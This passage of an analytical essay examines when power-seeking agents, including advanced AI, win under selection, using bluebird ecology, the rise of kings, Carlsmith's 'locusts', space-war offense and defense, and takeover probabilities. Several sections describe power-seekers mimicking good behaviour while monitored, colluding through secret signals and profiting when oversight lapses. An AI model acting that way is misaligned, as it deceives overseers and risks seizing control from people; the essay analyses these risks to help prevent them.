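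A penalty for complexity may also stop an invasion by mutants that secretly cooperate with each other. The stable altruists earn 0.469 from each other, though they could each earn 0.5. A mutant that chose 0.75 with them and 1 with its own kind would tie with them and do better with its fellow mutants, a trick that biologists and economists call the secret handshake. Power-seekers could use it too, by behaving normally with everyone else and cooperating fully among themselves. DiGiovanni and colleagues reply that such a strategy is more complicated than a plain habit, so it can't invade a population with that habit if complexity is penalized. This would be weak protection against an advanced AI agent, for which the extra thought would probably be a small burden.

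### The same behaviour from different motives

If selection continues for long enough, surviving agents probably have to behave in ways that are fit in their environment, and a capable power-seeker can learn most of those ways. That is a good reason not to expect retaliation, coalitions or inspections to remove every agent that wants power. These pressures can make such an agent behave well, but they won't remove it if it always does.

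But the same reasoning applies to agents with other motives. An altruist and a committed egoist who both choose 0.75 have identical payoffs, so selection favors neither, just as training in the behavioral selection model doesn't favor one motive over another when both earn the same reward. Chance or the makeup of the initial population determines which becomes common. If long selection produces agents that all act as if they wanted power, some may want it, and others may have habits or loyalties that lead to the same actions.

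The difference matters when the environment changes. Suppose that honest agents and calculating power-seekers grow equally fast under good monitoring, but in one generation out of ten the monitoring fails and the power-seekers grow 20% faster. Their numbers relative to the honest agents would double in about 40 generations, even though nobody could have told the two apart in the other nine generations of every ten. If calculating and keeping up appearances slows the power-seekers' growth by 1% in every generation, they still gain about 9% on the honest agents every ten generations, but if it slows their growth by 2%, they lose about 2% over the same period.

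## When is power-seeking the fitter trait after all?

The calculating power-seeker gained on honest agents only while monitoring failed. In some environments, power-seekers go unrestrained for long periods or permanently. For instance, hawks take over when fights do little harm compared with the prize. Power-seeking can also win when there is unclaimed land to grab, or when the people who would punish it are weak, divided or slow. It can also win when a leader gets too far ahead for anyone to retaliate, or when the winner can rewrite the rules that decide who succeeds.

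### Unclaimed land

Bluebirds nest in tree holes that they can't make. According to Science News' *Tough-guy bluebirds need a frontier*, logging and farming in the late 1930s destroyed the old trees with good holes in the valleys of western Montana. People later put up nest boxes, and mountain bluebirds moved in. Western bluebirds followed and have been rapidly driving them out.

Renée Duckworth and Alex Badyaev traced this change through three decades of records, and Duckworth tested males in eight areas for aggression between 2001 and 2005. They reported in 2007 that especially aggressive male western bluebirds led the expansion. Aggression declined over the following generations behind the front, where no mountain bluebirds remained. So aggression seems to have helped males while they could take territories from a milder species, and to have lost its advantage afterwards.

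Duckworth, Belloni and Anderson (2015), in *Cycles of species replacement emerge from locally induced maternal effects*, found that mothers contribute to the rise and fall of aggression in western bluebirds, so selection on genes may not be the whole explanation. Sons from eggs laid early in a clutch tend to become aggressive and leave home, while sons from later eggs tend to be milder and stay. When nest holes are scarce, females lay more of their sons early. In six populations, the more crowded the birds were, the fewer sons came from late eggs.

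Crowding and scarce holes usually go together, so to separate their effects the researchers also followed one population for ten years while adding nest boxes. In years with many boxes, females laid more sons late in the laying order, even though those years also had more bluebirds. A female may detect a shortage of holes by how often other species try to take her nest. They tried 1.75 times an hour on territories with a single hole, but 0.65 times an hour where the researchers had added spare holes. Females without spare holes also put more male hormones into their eggs.

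These results suggest a cycle. Mothers in a crowded patch produce aggressive sons, who leave and seize large territories elsewhere. Their mates have plenty of nest holes and produce milder sons, who stay until the new patch is crowded too. The link between hormones and laying order rests on only 15 clutches, so that step is less certain. But if the account is right, aggression could rise and fall without much genetic change, because selection has favoured mothers who produce aggressive sons when aggression is useful.

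The mountain bluebirds had arrived first and still lost, so arriving first isn't enough if an animal can't hold what it claims. Aggression doesn't always help newcomers either. In *Unravelling the causes and consequences of dispersal syndromes in a wild passerine*, Nicolaus, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied pied flycatchers, including some they had forced to move. In newly colonised areas, aggressive birds had more young in some years and fewer in others. They suggest that aggression helps newcomers most in harsh conditions, such as when food is short.

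A frontier can also mislead us about which trait is fitter. Fast travellers gather at the edge of an expanding population because slow ones can't keep up, and the fast ones breed with each other. They may be common there even if they leave fewer young. *Dispersal Polymorphism and the Speed of Biological Invasions* mentions speckled wood butterflies as a species in which the better travellers are less fertile.

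A frontier's long-run effect depends on what happens when it closes. In the earlier example of grabbers and sharers, suppose environment A, where grabbers spread, is a frontier, and environment B, where they declined, is the same land once it is full. After ten generations of A, the sharers need nine generations of B to regain the lead, and they would never regain it if the first claim to land were permanent.

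### Weak, divided or slow punishers

In the model by Gavrilets and colleagues, a dominator could keep his victims below the threshold for alliances without becoming any stronger himself. Two members with an affinity of 10 help each other 89% of the time. If he picks his fights in private, their shared fights might add only half as much affinity. If he also keeps them apart, so that their affinity fades twice as fast, it will level off at 2.5, and they will help each other about 16% of the time. The real drop would be larger, because people who help each other less also share fewer fights.

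Punishers can also fail by being too slow, even when they are united and strong. Suppose a firm grows 20% a year faster than its competitors by breaking the law, until a court confiscates half of everything it owns. If the court takes three years, the firm ends up 14% behind where it would have been had it obeyed the law, but if the court takes five, the firm ends up 24% ahead (1.2⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.24). Confiscation deters the firm only if it comes within about three years and ten months.

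Punishing open bullies may also favour secret ones. Some people think forager norms against bragging and threats mostly selected for skill at pretending to obey those norms while plotting with allies. That is hard to test, and it raises the question of why psychopaths are so rare if secret ruthlessness works so well. One answer is frequency dependence, meaning that deceivers do best when nearly everyone around them is trusting and lose their advantage as they become more common.

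### Too far ahead to punish

Even quick and united punishers can fail if they wait until the leader is stronger than all of them combined. Suppose twenty rivals start out equal, and nineteen of them grow by 10% a year. If the twentieth grows by 20% a year, it takes about 34 years to match the other nineteen combined, which gives them plenty of time to act. If it doubles every year, they have less than five years.

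The rival that escapes in this way needn't be the strongest at the start. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that a country far behind the leading economy could overtake it by being first to build a Dyson swarm, an enormous set of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. On this view, no economy on Earth could compete with that much energy, so the swarm's owner would control what came next. But other countries could see the construction, and the swarm would be much easier to attack in its early stages than when finished. The builder's success therefore depends on how long it stays vulnerable as well as how fast it grows.

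### Changing the rules

If coalitions kept forager bands equal for tens of thousands of years, the rise of kings is puzzling. People began farming more than ten thousand years ago. The first states, with rulers, taxes and slaves, appeared in Mesopotamia several thousand years later.

One likely reason is that farmers have more to lose by leaving. Suppose that a forager family gathers 20 units of food and could get 18 in another band. A bully can take only 2 before the family is better off elsewhere. A farming family that harvests 20 might get only 8 if it abandoned its field and stored grain, so a lord can take nearly 12. The lord could collect almost 1,200 units from a hundred such families, enough to feed nearly 60 guards at 20 units each. The bully would collect 200 from the same number of families, enough to feed ten.

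A lord with guards to protect him can change which behaviour succeeds. He can forbid families to leave, make plotting a capital crime, give the best fields to informers and pass his position to his son. In a forager band, someone who united the others against a bully protected everyone's food and might earn their respect, but under the lord the same person would lose their farm or be killed.

This is the most worrying of the conditions, because coalitions, freedom to leave and monitoring restrain a power-seeker only while he can't abolish them. But the lord's rules don't necessarily make power-seeking common. He has good reason to get rid of ambitious neighbours and keep obedient ones, as breeders did with dogs. Most of the people who prosper under him may therefore be less inclined to seek power than foragers were.

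Farming doesn't fully explain the return of hierarchy. Farming villages existed long before states, and the slave-keeping peoples of the Pacific Northwest coast were foragers. Stored food that is hard to carry away may matter more than how people get it. We also can't infer much about what kind of person became king from the fact that kings existed, since many of them inherited the throne. The rules can also change back. Over the last few centuries, people in many countries have forced their rulers to accept elections and courts.

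### Can goodness compete?

In a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether agents with good values would lose to agents without them in the long run, even after engineers learn to make AI pursue whatever goals they choose. He assumed that AI will eventually do nearly all work better than people can.

There is a simple argument that good agents wouldn't lose out to ruthless ones. An agent that wants a happy universe and one that wants a universe full of paperclips can gather resources in the same way, and differ only in how they eventually use them. This is the strategy-stealing assumption, which Carlsmith takes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. It reverses the argument that a power-seeker can copy good behaviour whenever that is useful, because here the good agent copies the ruthless one.

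Carlsmith's main counterexample is a value system he compares to locusts. Agents with these values want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. They would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, while an agent that wanted to use the galaxy, even for paperclips, would refuse.

A small difference in speed could matter a great deal over such distances. If the locusts set out ten million years late but travelled 1% faster, they would catch up after about a billion years and reach everything beyond that point first. But nobody could travel 1% faster than settlers already moving at more than 99.01% of the speed of light.

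Carlsmith separates this problem from arms races and other contests that leave everyone worse off. Two paperclip-makers who burn galaxies in a race would both prefer to slow down, so they have a reason to make a deal. Locusts want to burn galaxies, so they have no such reason, and better communication wouldn't help much.

He also suggests several less exotic disadvantages that good values might have:

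- Good agents may refuse to lie, steal or break promises.
- The most effective strategy may involve suffering or tyranny, which a good agent wants to avoid for its own sake.
- Good agents may have frail humans to protect.
- They may spend effort on making sure that their successors keep their values.
- Bad values may be easier to persuade people of.
- Agents that stop to think about whether they are doing the right thing may fall behind those that don't.

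Some of these could handicap a bad agent too. A paperclip-maker might have rigid rules of its own or want its successors to stay loyal to paperclips. When an audience member raised this, Carlsmith admitted that choosing locusts as the competitor was a bit of a cheat, since he could search all possible values for the ones that beat his. He also doubted that competitiveness has a single scale. A shark beats a gorilla in water and loses to it on land, and there may be loops where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. That makes it harder to argue that competition must end with locusts, though he thinks there is some pressure in that direction whenever agents start to value power for its own sake.

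His remedy is to prevent such agents from being created or growing strong enough to matter. It might require limits on space settlement, reproduction, new technology or weapons. He finds this frightening, because whoever enforced the limits would need great foresight and enormous power. The result could be a dictatorship, or a stagnant world where nobody may try anything new. The enforcer could also change the rules of selection, as the lord did to become so hard to remove.

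Carlsmith still thinks the best futures would probably need a good deal of this control. He is less sure how bad the alternative would be. Locusts that build spaceships have to be intelligent, and intelligence might bring consciousness. Their world might also be as varied as an ecosystem. But he doubts that beauty or kindness to the weak would survive by accident, and thinks the risk is too serious for us to simply let competition run.

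### Is it easier to attack or defend?

How much locusts could destroy depends partly on whether they could take galaxies that others had already settled. A reader commenting on *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* put the chance that defence is easier than attack at about 80%. The reader argued that because things in space are far apart, an owner can use a small fraction of its resources on defence and force an attacker to use far more. On that view, leaving locusts alone would lose only about 20% of the future's value.

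In *War in space*, Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours presents the AI researcher Beren Millidge's detailed version of this case. The scenario is a war between two neighbouring galaxies, each controlled by one civilisation with the best technology that known physics allows. The attacker has three kinds of weapon.

The first is a laser powered by a whole galaxy. It could deliver 10³⁵ watts to a planet, enough to blow the Earth apart in about a millisecond. (Wiblin says microseconds, but his own figures imply the longer time.) The target would get no warning, because nothing travels faster than light. But the attacker sees the target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive, so it would miss anything that moves unpredictably. Millidge compares attacking scattered, moving habitats to "trying to punch holes in a fog."

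The second is a projectile that travels at close to the speed of light and steers towards its target. If it travelled at 90% of light speed, a defender who saw the launch would have more than a quarter of a million years to prepare. A laser could then push the projectile slightly off course with much less energy than the attacker used to launch it.

The third is an invasion fleet, which has to slow down when it arrives. *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes Millidge on why this is so difficult. The ships must carry their own braking fuel, and the attacker must use still more fuel to accelerate that fuel. The ships' exhaust would also be visible for thousands of years.

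Wiblin concludes that whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it. Even an AI that only wanted paperclips would get more of them by staying at home than by invading its neighbours. This holds only if the defender has already spread out and prepared, which humanity hasn't done.

Other writers disagree about who has the advantage. *Colder Wars* argues that the threat of retaliation won't keep the peace in space, so pre-emptive strikes are almost guaranteed. *In Defense of Space Offense* (Kleitz, 2025) argues that conflict in space favours the side that seizes the initiative, and that the best defence is an immediate counterattack. Kleitz writes about rivalry between states, whose satellites are much closer together than galaxies, so he and Millidge could both be right. A civilisation might be in most danger early, while its settlements are few and close together.

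Defence between galaxies could also be harder than it looks. One reply to the 80% estimate argued that the most efficient structures may be too large to dodge, so a civilisation that wants to be safe would have to give them up. Another raised vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy whatever it reached. The reader who gave the estimate thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that someone could cause this, but didn't count it as an attack because nobody gains resources from it. That definition is reasonable, but under it defence could count as easier than attack even if someone could destroy everything this way.

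The estimate of a 20% loss also seems too optimistic because strong defences, while they discourage conquest, make it more valuable to claim territory first. If owners can easily defend what they have, locusts would keep every galaxy they reached first, and a race to settle would favour whoever spent the least time thinking beforehand. In Wiblin's account, too, a brief period of settlement largely determines who owns what for billions of years.

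Alexander Turner, who worked on the 2021 theorem about reward functions, has described a case where separation completely protects people from an AI. You live in one half of a universe and the AI lives in the other. Once you have given it a goal, the two halves can't affect each other or exchange messages. If the AI considers only what its actions can cause, it has no reason to try to kill or control you. You might still have given it a bad goal, and it might make its own half worthless.

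Turner argues that the danger from power-seeking depends partly on the structure of the environment. He thinks that in the real world, an AI with the wrong goals and enough ability would usually be dangerous to people. But the example of the two halves shows that one population can outgrow another without displacing it. A locust in the far half could multiply a thousand times faster than you and be much fitter by any count of copies, and you would still keep all your land.

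### Fit on average or in charge

A power-seeker can also end up in control even when power-seeking is not the fitter trait. In the earlier example of twenty equal rivals, each has 5% of the world's resources and can either keep that share or bid for total control. If a bid has a 3% chance of success and failure ruins the bidder, the expected share from bidding is 3%, so a rival does better on average by keeping its 5%.

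Now suppose all twenty bid in turn until one succeeds. The chance that every bid fails is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. So the chance that one of them gains control of everything is about 46%, even though the bids reduce each rival's expected share from 5% to 2.3%.

The same thing can happen when only some of the rivals seek power. Suppose five bid, fifteen stay quiet, and the survivors divide whatever a failed bidder leaves. The bidders average 2.8% each and the quiet rivals 5.7%. Power-seeking is half as fit here, but there is still a 14% chance that a power-seeker will rule.

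If five new bidders appear in every generation, the chance that one has taken control reaches 78% after ten generations. The quiet rivals have better prospects at the start of each generation, but they have to survive every bid, and a single successful bid is enough to take control. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (JordanStone, 2025) makes a similar argument about weapons that could destroy a galaxy. Even if each independent civilisation is very unlikely to use one, the risk adds up until disaster is almost inevitable, unless something governs them all.

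Selection between the rivals stops once one of them has everything, because no quiet rival is left whose share could grow. Quiet rivals would do better on average if the world were run again from the beginning, but the ruler won't give them another chance. A historian who saw only that a power-seeker ended up in charge might conclude that power-seeking was the better strategy, which would be the same mistake as judging bakery chains by the five largest.

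Total control could be worth more than all twenty shares put together if a single ruler could increase the world's resources, perhaps by settling space without opposition. If the increase were more than two thirds, a 3% chance of ruling would be worth more than a safe 5% share, and bidding would be fitter on average even though 97% of bids failed. But we couldn't learn this from seeing someone win, since a winner is possible whether or not bidding is fitter.

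Making power-seeking unprofitable is therefore not enough to prevent a takeover. Harsher penalties for failure help only if they deter bids, and some bidders may be too reckless or overconfident to be deterred. With twenty bidders, cutting each one's chance of success from 3% to 1.5% would reduce the risk of a takeover from 46% to 26%. Cutting the number of bidders to ten instead would have about the same effect. Selection can also reduce the number of bidders if ambition is inherited and bids keep failing, but this takes many generations, and a single successful bid can end the process in the first generation.
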